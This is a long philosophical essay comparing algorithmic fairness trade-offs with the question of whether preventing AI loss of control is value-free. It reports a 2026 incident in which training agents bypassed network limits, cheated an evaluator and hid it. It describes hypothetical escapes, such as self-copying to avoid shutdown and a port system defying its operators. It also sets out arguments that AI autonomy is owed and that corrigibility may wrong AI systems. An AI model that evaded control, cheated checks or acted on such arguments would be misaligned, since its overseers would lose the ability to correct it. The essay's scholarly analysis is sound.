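# Loss of control over AI as a harm to everyone, compared with fairness as a choice about who bears the burden

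## Why fairness came to be seen as value-laden, and what loss of control means

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop the systems. Some people think preventing this is a different kind of problem from making algorithms fair, because fairness requires someone to decide which group bears a burden, while AI systems that escaped human control would harm everyone. Whether that contrast holds depends on what the fairness researchers found and on what "loss of control" includes.

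### How fairness became a question of allocation

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people. Its best-known results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Critics and defenders measured bias against Black defendants in different ways and reached opposite conclusions.

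Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why that hope usually fails. Suppose a tool labels each defendant high risk or low risk. Four quantities describe how it performs on a group:

- p, the share of the group with the outcome in question, here reoffending (also called the base rate)
- PPV, the positive predictive value: of the people labelled high risk, the share who do reoffend
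- FNR, the false negative rate: of the people who reoffend, the share whom the tool had labelled low risk
- FPR, the false positive rate: of the people who do not reoffend, the share whom the tool had labelled high risk

An identity ties the four together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting the high-risk labels. Correct ones make up (1 − FNR) × p of the group, and for each correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong labels as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who do not reoffend.

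Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each group, so a high-risk label is equally reliable in both, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
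| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who would never have reoffended, those in Group A are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in Group B. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Because the groups' base rates differ, equalising two of the measures makes the third unequal.

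The gap between the two groups' false positive rates can be closed or left at 20% and 5%, but each option puts the burden on different people. Cutting Group A's false positive rate to 5% while holding its PPV at 0.8 raises its false negative rate to 80%, so the tool misses 400 future reoffenders instead of 100. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its false negative rate the same puts a high-risk label on 120 more people who would not have reoffended, catches no additional reoffenders, and lowers Group B's PPV to 0.5.

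Chouldechova shows how these errors can affect punishment, using a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. In the example above, if the label adds two years, members of Group A who do not reoffend serve on average 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 years more than their counterparts in Group B. Where a high-risk label brings extra support instead of a penalty, as some American programmes intend, the same error rates have quite different effects. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

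Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result for tools that output probabilities. They set out three conditions. First, a score should mean the same thing in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of people scored at 30% have the outcome. Second, people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should be true of people who do not have the outcome. They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and that even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two exceptions. The result holds whether a computer or a panel of human experts assigns the scores.

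The identity shows both exceptions. When the values of p are equal, the two sides match. A perfect predictor has a PPV of 1 and an FNR of 0, which makes the false positive rate zero for everybody. Better prediction therefore eases the conflict, but only perfect prediction removes it. Outside those cases, somebody has to choose which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and their theorem could not have settled the choice. Such a question is *value-laden*, meaning that evidence alone cannot answer it, because the answer also depends on what one thinks good, fair or worth risking. It is also a *distributive question*, one about how benefits, burdens or risks are divided among people.

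### Misalignment, deception, loss of control and takeover

Four terms from research on AI safety need similar care, since people use them loosely and the argument turns on them.

*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had required identical behaviour in training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's good performance which aim it had learned.

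In the same report, *deception* means behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions. The definition refers only to outputs and their effects, so it applies whether or not the system is conscious. For example, one game-playing AI failed to answer another player and explained this by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.

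Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* strictly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself onto servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Other official definitions set different thresholds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, refers to humans who "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", which might include cases well short of permanent escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining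 control, but includes cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues discuss only the active kind, which is also what people usually mean when they claim that loss of control would be bad for everyone.

*Takeover* is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. For example, AI systems running a country's weapons, power grid and banks might refuse further instructions and control so much that no government could dislodge them. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity plausible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that discussion of loss of control, the broader term, typically concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems. But humans can lose control without any AI gaining it,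 as would happen if malfunctioning agents knocked out payments and electricity across a continent.

An incident in 2026 fits some of these terms but not others. Between May and July, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This was misalignment, and the attempt to hide the cheating fits the definition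 of deception. It was not loss of control by the stricter definition, because people stopped the agents, and it was nowhere near takeover. The panel cautions that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans would keep control of more capable ones. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the vocabulary itself, arguing that it sidelines corporate liability.

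### Two fields, two descriptions of harm

The contrast between dividing burdens and preventing a common disaster matches how researchers describe AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, characterise AI ethics as concerned with "immediate, systemic, and distributive harms" and trace AI safety to worries about existential risk. In their summary, alignment is a problem of control in AI safety and a problem of justice in AI ethics.

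To measure the separation, they also used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both lists. In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. That figure deserves some caution, because the keyword lists define the camps and just over half of the authors in the network had work matching both lists. Still, people who work on bias mostly do not write with people who work on scheming AI.

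The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses similar language. In its July Preliminary Report, it listed present harms such as deepfake sexual abuse and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and wrote that many "fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged populations". It raised the lack of reliable methods for controlling autonomous systems in a separate passage on catastrophic outcomes, without saying there who would suffer most.

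This description of the fields may be wrong. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) document the same tendency to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems and to treat bias or privacy as marginal, and they think it is a mistake. They prefer to count research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Fairness and control then belong to one field, and anyone who claims a difference between them has to argue for it case by case.

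### Where values can enter

Anyone arguing for it has to say which difference they mean. Values can enter a decision about a harmful outcome in at least three places, and the recidivism example includes all three.

Almost everyone agrees that it is bad to punish a person for a crime he was never going to commit, and bad to release someone who goes on to hurt people.

There is the matter of who bears it. Chouldechova's identity makes this unavoidable whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

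Even if there were only one group, someone would have to decide how high a chance of reoffending justifies the high-risk label. Suppose that failing to flag a reoffender is r times as bad as flagging someone who wouldn't reoffend. Then flagging a person whose chance of reoffending is q does less expected harm than not flagging them when q × r exceeds 1 − q, or equivalently when q exceeds 1/(1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to upwards of 15. The cutoff is about 28% if r is 2.6 and about 6% if r is 15. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending is therefore low risk on the first estimate and high risk on the second, even though everyone agrees about the facts of his case and about which outcomes are bad.

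LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws a similar distinction for AI alignment in general. Instead of asking whether a system is aligned, he would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. "For whom" concerns whose interests count, while "enough" and "at what cost" concern how much failure one will accept.

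### The argument, in premises

The case for treating loss of control differently can now be put in three lines:

1. Making an algorithm fair means dividing burdens among groups.
2. Loss of control would harm every group.
3. Therefore preventing loss of control requires no choice between groups.

The claim does not cover all of AI alignment, which is plainly value-laden on most accounts. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. Someone could accept that conclusion and still think that keeping the ability to switch a system off is a separate and less divisive task. The second premise concerns only how bad loss of control would be if it happened, so experts who disagree widely about its likelihood can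 still agree on the premise.

"Harm every group" can mean that every value system condemns the outcome, or that everyone would suffer it. Everyone condemns wrongful punishment but only a minority suffers it, which is why fairness remained a question of who bears the burden despite the agreement. The contrast with fairness therefore depends on both meanings. Both apply when Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, calls uncontrolled AI a threat that "none of its members would choose".

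People who accept the whole argument hold what can be called the *shared-harm view*, that loss of control is bad by nearly every value system and so preventing it is not value-laden in the way fairness is. Supporters of the *contested-harm view* reject the second premise because they think some outcomes counted as loss of control are not bad by every value system. Supporters of the *distributive-risk view* can accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. They argue that agreeing on how bad an outcome is does not settle who may expose whom to how much risk of it, or for what benefit.

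## The case that loss of control is bad by nearly every value system

To show that nearly every value system condemns loss of control, supporters of the shared-harm view usually start from the worst case, human extinction.

### Whatever people value, extinction ends it

Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, begins with someone who thinks that art is the only thing that makes life worth living. This person could go into finance to fund artists, or campaign for government spending on the arts. But nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead, so the art lover also has a reason to care about ways the world might end. Leech reasons in three steps:

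1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy all aesthetic experience and prevent any more of it.
3. Reducing the risk of extinction is therefore good, if only because it protects the conditions for aesthetic experience.

The same argument applies to values other than art. Leech replaces "aesthetic experience" with a blank and borrows Caspar Oesterheld's list of more than a hundred things that could fill it. The list includes love, knowledge and justice, as well as greed, punctuality, communism and property. A communist and a defender of private property want incompatible societies, but both societies need people to live in them. Both therefore need humanity to survive, even if neither values survival for its own sake.

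Leech claims that the argument holds whatever people's goals are, but not under every moral framework. It works for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good the results are and so want more of whatever is good. Someone who thinks morality means being loyal oneself may not care how much loyalty the future contains. Leech exempts such people, along with egoists, people who think life is generally bad, and several other groups.

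AI systems might also take over but leave people alive. Art and loyalty could then carry on, so the second step would need a different premise, that the new rulers would ruin whatever people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a premise like this. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes his prediction that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one can remove almost all the value. For example, an AI that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. If he is right, almost any takeover by misaligned systems would be about as bad as extinction by almost everyone's values. But Carlsmith does not find the argument conclusive, and it is weakest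 for systems whose values are close to human ones.

### Ord's five foundations

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to extend the agreement beyond consequentialists in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction, a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would all destroy that potential, so an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies five arguments for avoiding such a catastrophe, based on the present, the future, the past, the virtues of civilisation and humanity's place in the cosmos.

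How many of the five a person can accept depends on whether they think possible future people count. On the *person-affecting view*, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist anyway. Possible future people also count on the *impersonal view*, so the harm of extinction also includes the loss of everything they would have had.

Ord's argument from the present is that a catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die. About 8 billion people are alive now. By comparison, Ord says in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, that the Black Death may have killed one in ten of the people then living. This argument requires no unusual philosophy, and it holds even on a person-affecting view.

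Loss of control could also prevent trillions of future people from living good lives, creating beauty and making discoveries that nobody now alive will see. On a person-affecting view, almost none of this loss counts, because someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. The harm that still counts is to people who will be born whatever happens, such as a baby due next month who would grow up under AI rule.

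Past generations made enormous sacrifices to build up humanity's knowledge, technology and prosperity. Ord suggests that people alive now may owe them a debt, which they can repay by passing the inheritance on. This argument appeals to duty, so it could persuade someone who does not think ethics is about producing the best results. It is unclear whether the argument works on a person-affecting view. Past generations did exist, and if it is possible to wrong the dead, then squandering what they built wrongs them. But most of the inheritance would go to people who would never exist if humanity died out, and on this view bringing them into existence does not count as benefiting them.

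Ord also treats humanity as a single agent that can have virtues and vices. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compares it to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and humans have existed for about 200,000, so humanity is about a fifth of the way through its life. On that scale, planning two election cycles ahead, or eight years, is like planning for the next eight hours. A teenager who risked her whole future for this afternoon would be imprudent and impatient, and Ord thinks humanity has the same faults. This criticism differs from an argument about results because it applies even if the gamble succeeds. Someone with a person-affecting view could accept it in full if humanity is an existing agent with its own interests, but if "humanity" only means the people now alive, prudence requires it to look ahead about one lifetime.

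The last argument is that humans may be the only rational agents in the universe, so their extinction would leave nobody to understand the universe. This could matter even to someone who did not care about welfare, but the argument fails on a person-affecting view, since no person bears the loss. It also applies less well to an AI takeover than to an asteroid strike, because the systems that took over might be rational agents. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he sometimes writes of "humanity or our rightful heirs", and that artificial intelligences might be such heirs if they could fulfil humanity's potential.

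A strict person-affecting view counts the billions of deaths but not the trillions of lives that would never begin. Those deaths are enough to support the shared-harm view, which requires only that the outcome be bad.

The five arguments may make ethics look more united than it is. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a debt to the past is a small and untypical part of duty-based ethics, and the prudence of civilisations is a similarly small part of virtue ethics. More typical parts of both traditions may count against giving extinction so much importance.

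The reviewer thinks that more ethical views condemn a permanent dystopia than condemn extinction, and that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other threats. Greaves (2023) makes a similar judgement in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She reports that philosophers dispute whether early human extinction would be very bad, or even bad at all, but expects the doubters still to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. A supporter of the shared-harm view can therefore argue that a takeover is bad for the people it kills, and that even those who would accept a peaceful extinction condemn a takeover that keeps people alive in misery. Neither objection applies to a takeover that doesn't kill people or make them miserable.

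### An outcome in which every group loses

For the contrast with fairness to hold, every group must also suffer from a takeover.

The recidivism tool gave 500 high-risk labels to Group A and 200 to Group B. If a court keeps the total at 700 but moves some labels from Group A to Group B to bring the false positive rates closer together, fewer people in Group A who would never have reoffended receive a label, and more such people in Group B do. The table below uses invented numbers to show the pattern, and a higher number means a group fares better.

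| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairness choice** | | |
| Leave the labels as they are | 4 | 8 |
| Move some labels from Group A to Group B | 6 | 6 |
| **Takeover** | | |
| AI systems take over | 0 | 0 |
| People prevent the takeover at no cost | 4 | 8 |

When the court moves the labels, Group A gains 2 and Group B loses 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's values. Someone who only adds up welfare would be indifferent, because the total is 12 either way. A *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would move the labels. Someone who thinks a label should mean the same thing in both groups would leave them where they are.

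Preventing the takeover raises Group A from 0 to 4 and Group B from 0 to 8. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who adds up welfare and the prioritarian both favour it, and they do not need to agree on how to weigh one group against the other. Someone who cared only about equality would prefer 0 and 0 to 4 and 8, but hardly anyone holds that view. Group B still fares twice as well as Group A, so the dispute about fairness remains unresolved.

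The definition of a Pareto improvement applies to individuals, but the table shows only groups. If even one person would do better under AI rulers than under human ones, preventing loss of control would not be a Pareto improvement.

The argument also depends on the words "at no cost", which mean that nobody gives up money, freedom or a medical treatment that AI might have discovered, and that nobody gains power over other people by preventing the loss of control. Whether that is realistic depends partly on technology. *Alignment is not enough* (Chan, 2023) describes two kinds of technical solution. One would work on any model, however capable, so developers would never have to choose between a safe system and a more capable one. The other would guarantee safety only up to some level of capability, and developers would have to stop there. Chan thought the second kind more plausible, given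 the state of research at the time. Stopping would require someone to give something up, possibly to prevent a takeover that would never have happened.

### Fighting over a poisoned banana

People who study human conflict often ask which humans an AI is supposed to be aligned with. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all of them all the time, and the post argues that aligning an AI with humans in general looks impossible for the same reason.

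Several readers of *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* answered that alignment does not require agreement about everything. One wrote, "Nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death." Another took alignment to mean ruling out a range of horrible results, above all human extinction. This reader didn't mind that the US government's values differed somewhat from their own, but would mind if it decided to kill them. The author replied that some groups do advocate human extinction and would call an AI aligned if it shared that goal.

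Carlsmith attributes a harsher answer to "the Yudkowskians" as a group. In his version, they have just warned that everyone is about to be killed, and the listener has turned to "monkey politics" and begun fighting over a poisoned banana that will kill whichever monkey wins it.

People racing to control a powerful AI imagine another row in the table, in which their own group gets 10 and its rival gets 2. The Yudkowskian reply is that no such row exists while nobody knows how to control the system, because the winner gets 0 as well. This is a claim about technology, so it would no longer hold if someone learned to control the system. It would then matter a great deal who controlled it.

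Carlsmith adds a practical reason to set the dispute aside, which does not depend on accepting Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. Asking whose values will win divides people and may encourage them to race. He still thinks people should ask how far human values differ.

It is harder to argue that deciding who should control AI can wait until we know how to control it. Chan imagines a technology company, Onus, announcing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any economically valuable computer-based task about as well as a human. Onus has also solved alignment, so the system does what the company intends. Chan thinks Onus should hand control to a more legitimate body, because nobody elected the company or its shareholders to represent humanity. But governments, rival companies and terrorist groups would try to seize the system, and a competitor might be only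 months behind. Setting up an international body that the most powerful states would join would take much longer than that. People therefore have to plan who will control such a system before anyone knows how to control it. The harm that loss of control would do to everyone is a reason to treat prevention as more urgent, but not to postpone this planning.

### Is avoiding what nobody wants "value-free"?

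Although Chan gives much weight to who is in charge, he calls alignment itself "value-free". He defines alignment as getting an AI to do what people want "without it trying to do things basically nobody would want", such as amassing power so that its creators cannot turn it off. He contrasts this with "strong alignment", in which an AI does what humans collectively value, or would value if they were more enlightened. Strong alignment probably requires solving hard problems in moral philosophy. Chan thinks the weaker kind does not, and he calls its core "basically unobjectionable", apart from a general objection to building powerful systems that people could misuse.

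In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad similarly separate the normative problem of which values to align AI systems with from the technical problem of making the systems act on whatever values people intend. If Chan is right, preventing loss of control is a purely technical problem.

When Chan posted *Alignment is not enough* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, one reader objected to the definition. The reader did not see how anyone could build an AI that avoids bad things nobody would want without making progress on what counts as one. If developers seemed to have succeeded and the AI then caused large changes in the world, the reader expected those bad things to happen anyway.

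The objection that classifying these harms requires moral philosophy has little force in the clearest cases, such as the killing of everyone on Earth, but it has more in others. Suppose an AI system running a country's ports defies the government and unloads grain for a starving province. The system has taken power that its operators did not give it. The government does not want this, but the people in the province do. To judge whether this is something "basically nobody" would want, someone has to decide how many people must object and whether those who are starving count for more.

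Another reader of *Alignment is not enough* suggested that what Chan calls alignment is closer to what researchers often call *corrigibility*, roughly a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. That gives the shared-harm view a narrower, more defensible claim. Engineers can test whether a system obeys a shutdown command without a theory of what is good, and the port system was clearly not corrigible. But a corrigible system would have followed the government's orders and let the province starve. Defining alignment as obedience keeps moral philosophy out of the definition but leaves open whose commands the system should obey and why obeying them is good.

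### From a bad outcome to the most important one

Even if takeover would be bad by nearly every value system, preventing it need not be nearly everyone's top priority. People sometimes make the stronger claim. The podcast episode *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents Ord as arguing that humanity's long-term future matters more than anything else. According to its introduction, this conclusion holds whether a listener's moral framework starts from consequences, rules, virtue or "just a sense of wonder about the universe".

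Leech finds it unsurprising that the end of the world is bad from many viewpoints. The argument becomes interesting only if reducing the risk is the most important thing to do under each of those values, which requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon and that people can do something about it. Leech thinks nobody can be very confident of either, although he sees good reasons to worry and plan. He also admits that he cannot give the exact discount rate (the rate at which later benefits count for less) at which the argument fails. He is 70% confident in the whole argument.

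These conditions fit into one comparison. Let Δ be the amount by which someone's work lowers the probability of extinction, F the total future amount of whatever they value, after discounting, and D the amount they could add by promoting it directly. Working on extinction risk is the better use of their time if

Δ × F > D

Suppose the art lover could either lower the risk by one in ten million or fund artists, which would add 50,000 person-years of art (a person-year is one person enjoying art for one year). Suppose also that 8 billion people would enjoy art every year for as long as humanity survives. The table shows how the choice depends on the discount rate. The undiscounted case assumes humanity survives another 800,000 years, roughly the time it has left if it lasts as long as a typical species.

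| Yearly discount rate | Future art, in years' worth at today's rate | Value of lowering the risk, in person-years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800,000 | 640 million | Lower the risk |
| 1% | 100 | 80,000 | Lower the risk |
| 5% | 20 | 16,000 | Fund artists |

In all three rows, the art lover thinks extinction would be terrible. Leech finds it implausible that promoting a value directly for one lifetime could outweigh all its future instances. He limits this claim to consequentialists who place reasonable weight on future lives, so it doesn't cover the last row.

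Estimates of the danger vary too, and Δ cannot be larger than the risk. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that Ord saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which together make 10%. He put the risk from all sources at one in six. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that someone more sceptical could end up with one in 1,000.

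A low probability of extinction weakens the case less than it might seem. Leech reports Ord's argument that if extinction is unlikely, the future is probably long, so there is more to lose. In a simple version, humanity faces the same extinction risk r every century. If it survives this century, it will last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r/2, so the expected gain is r/2 × 1/r, or half a century, whether r is one in six or one in 1,000.

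Half a century of civilisation is a great deal, but far less than trillions of lives. The stakes become that large only if the danger is temporary, and Ord thinks humanity might reduce it. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 2,000 in every later century, the upper limit he gives for natural threats such as asteroids. Halving this century's risk then adds 1/12 × 2,000, or about 167 centuries. So two people who agree about how bad extinction is and how likely it is this century can still differ by a factor of more than 300 on the value of preventing it, because they expect different levels of risk in later centuries.

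Some people would also refuse to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares saving 100 people for certain with a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's whole potential. Even someone who thinks this potential is worth billions of times more than the 100 lives may be reluctant to take the gamble. The reviewer adds that refusing is surprisingly hard to justify, because it means giving up other principles that seem innocuous.

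Similar uncertainty affects people who set the distant future aside. Leech considered exempting people with a person-affecting view from having to act, but decided that they probably have to act too if the chance of extinction within 80 years is high enough, perhaps 1%. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. What a donor should do depends on how many of those deaths a donation would prevent, and Leech's readers cited very different figures. One used a model by Gregory Lewis to put the cost of saving a present life by reducing existential risk at $100,000, compared with $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 for work on AI. Bed nets save nearly 29 times as many lives per dollar as reducing existential risk if the first figure is right, but less than a third as many as AI work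 if the second is right, even at $1,000 per life. Both readers counted only people alive today, and neither disputed that killing them all would be bad.

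## The case that some of these outcomes are not bad on every view

A few people think human extinction would be no loss. Many more think that humans could give up power to AI systems, or lose it slowly, without anything terrible happening. Both beliefs count against the claim that loss of control is bad by nearly every value system, but the more popular one concerns much milder outcomes than extinction.

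### Who would welcome extinction?

In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech argued that almost any goal gives people a reason to prevent extinction. He also listed the people who can ignore his argument, most of whom do not want humanity to die out. A parochialist, in his terms, thinks her duties to people close to her outweigh her duties to any number of distant strangers. She would rather look after her sick mother than work on extinction risk, but she doesn't want AI systems to kill her mother. Leech also exempts people who are almost certain that nothing can reduce the risk and people who refuse to base moral decisions on probabilities, though both groups can think extinction would be terrible.

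Kantians, Aristotelians and followers of some religions are exempt for another reason. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between honouring a value (living by it) and promoting it (bringing about more of it). Someone who honours honesty tells the truth even when a lie would make other people more honest. Leech thinks such a person need not work against extinction unless preventing it is a duty or part of one, such as care for others. But a company that knowingly builds a system likely to kill people breaks moral rules, so people with this kind of ethics may condemn an AI catastrophe more firmly than a natural one such as an asteroid strike.

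Absolute negative utilitarians think that only suffering matters. For them, a painless end to all sentient life would be the best possible outcome, because no suffering would remain. They would not necessarily welcome an AI takeover, because it could be painful or fill the universe with AI systems that suffer.

Leech puts antinatalists in the same group, as people who think life is generally bad in itself. But an antinatalist might hope that people stop having children and still regard killing people as murder.

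Some deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, think the Earth would be better off without humans. Leech points out that they would need a catastrophe that killed every human but spared other life. He expects artificial risks to threaten all life, so he thinks deep ecologists have to oppose them too. One of his readers added that the brightening sun will probably wipe out animals and plants in 500 million to a billion years unless humans intervene, perhaps by putting reflective material between the Earth and the sun. Leech doubted this would persuade many deep ecologists because, as he understands them, they want nature to take its course without people, even if that leaves less of it in the end.

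So only a small part of Leech's list consists of people who welcome extinction, and most of those would attach conditions. A reader raised a more serious challenge. Leech had argued that extinction is bad because it would end good things such as art and love, but it would also end suffering and cruelty, so the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Leech asked how many people make avoiding such things their primary value. The reader replied that people probably agree more about what is bad than about what is good, so the question is how much weight each deserves.

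This objection applies to people with ordinary values. Suppose someone gives the future a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −200, with extinction at 0. The expected value is 60 − 80 = −20, so by her own values extinction would be better. Leech admits that his verdict could reverse if, for example, detailed simulations of people turned out to matter morally and the moral circle stopped expanding. To say that extinction is bad for everything people value, one has to expect the future to be good on balance. Most people expect that, but the expectation depends on a prediction as well as on their values.

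### Could AI systems be worthy heirs?

Ord allowed that artificial intelligences might be humanity's "rightful heirs". Some people go further and think humanity's purpose is to produce such heirs. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which describes humans as "an intermediary step. A bootloader, if you will." A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Elon Musk has used the same image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight this idea, which he associated with Google co-founder Larry Page. She has also overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she doesn't think the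 position is common.

This position challenges the impersonal case against extinction. If AI systems went on to live good lives and make discoveries, their lives would take the place of the trillions of future lives that Ord worries about, and on an impersonal view that replacement would not be a loss.

A simple model shows what this implies. Let F be the value that future humans would create if humanity survived, w × F the value that AI successors would create instead, and D the harm of killing everyone alive now. Someone who only adds up value would prefer replacement if

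wF − F > D, or equivalently w > 1 + D/F

If the future is worth 1,000 times as much as D, successors need to do only 0.1% better than humans for this person to approve of the killing. If they do 0.1% worse, the total loss is twice D, because the deaths and the poorer future each account for a loss of D. The verdict therefore depends on a tiny difference that nobody can measure. If only conscious beings matter and the successors are not conscious, w is zero.

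Few people think killing can be justified by the value of whoever replaces the victims. Someone can believe that AI systems would make excellent heirs and still think it wrong to murder eight billion people to make room for them. A person-affecting view gives almost no weight to the future lives, for or against, so the judgment rests on the deaths. Believing that AI systems would be worthy heirs does change how someone judges a peaceful succession, in which people live out their lives and AI systems gradually inherit the world.

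### Human control and moral success

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett (2025) objects that people who discuss AI risk equate avoiding human disempowerment with securing a good future. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and decision-making power but go on living alongside AI systems and trading with them. He defends something like this peaceful outcome without wanting humans to disappear.

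He compares humans to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Landowners lost their dominance within one or two centuries, but many individual aristocrats prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Similarly, if humans own the whole economy today and later own only 5% of one that is a hundred times larger, they would be five times as rich.

Barnett argues that it should not matter morally whether a mind is biological. We let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and become powerful, so he sees no reason to refuse the same freedoms to an equally sophisticated AI system. He asks readers to imagine parents "aligning" a genetically engineered child so that it exists entirely to serve them, and rewriting its preferences by force if it develops harmless ones of its own. Most people would be horrified. He thinks researchers propose much the same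 treatment for AI systems, and that what a system is made of cannot justify treating it differently from the child.

The comparison works only if AI systems have minds that matter morally. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that outcomes are good to the extent that they satisfy preferences, and he expects advanced systems to have rich preferences. Someone who thinks moral standing requires feeling, and doubts that software can feel, will not find the comparison disturbing. Barnett also accepts that humans know far less about how AI systems will behave than about how children grow up, which justifies giving AI systems freedoms slowly.

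Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against creating human-grade AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. If AI systems have moral status, making them corrigible, so that they accept correction and shutdown, could itself wrong them. AI systems would then be one of the groups whose interests count, so a takeover would not be a loss for every group, and preventing it would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

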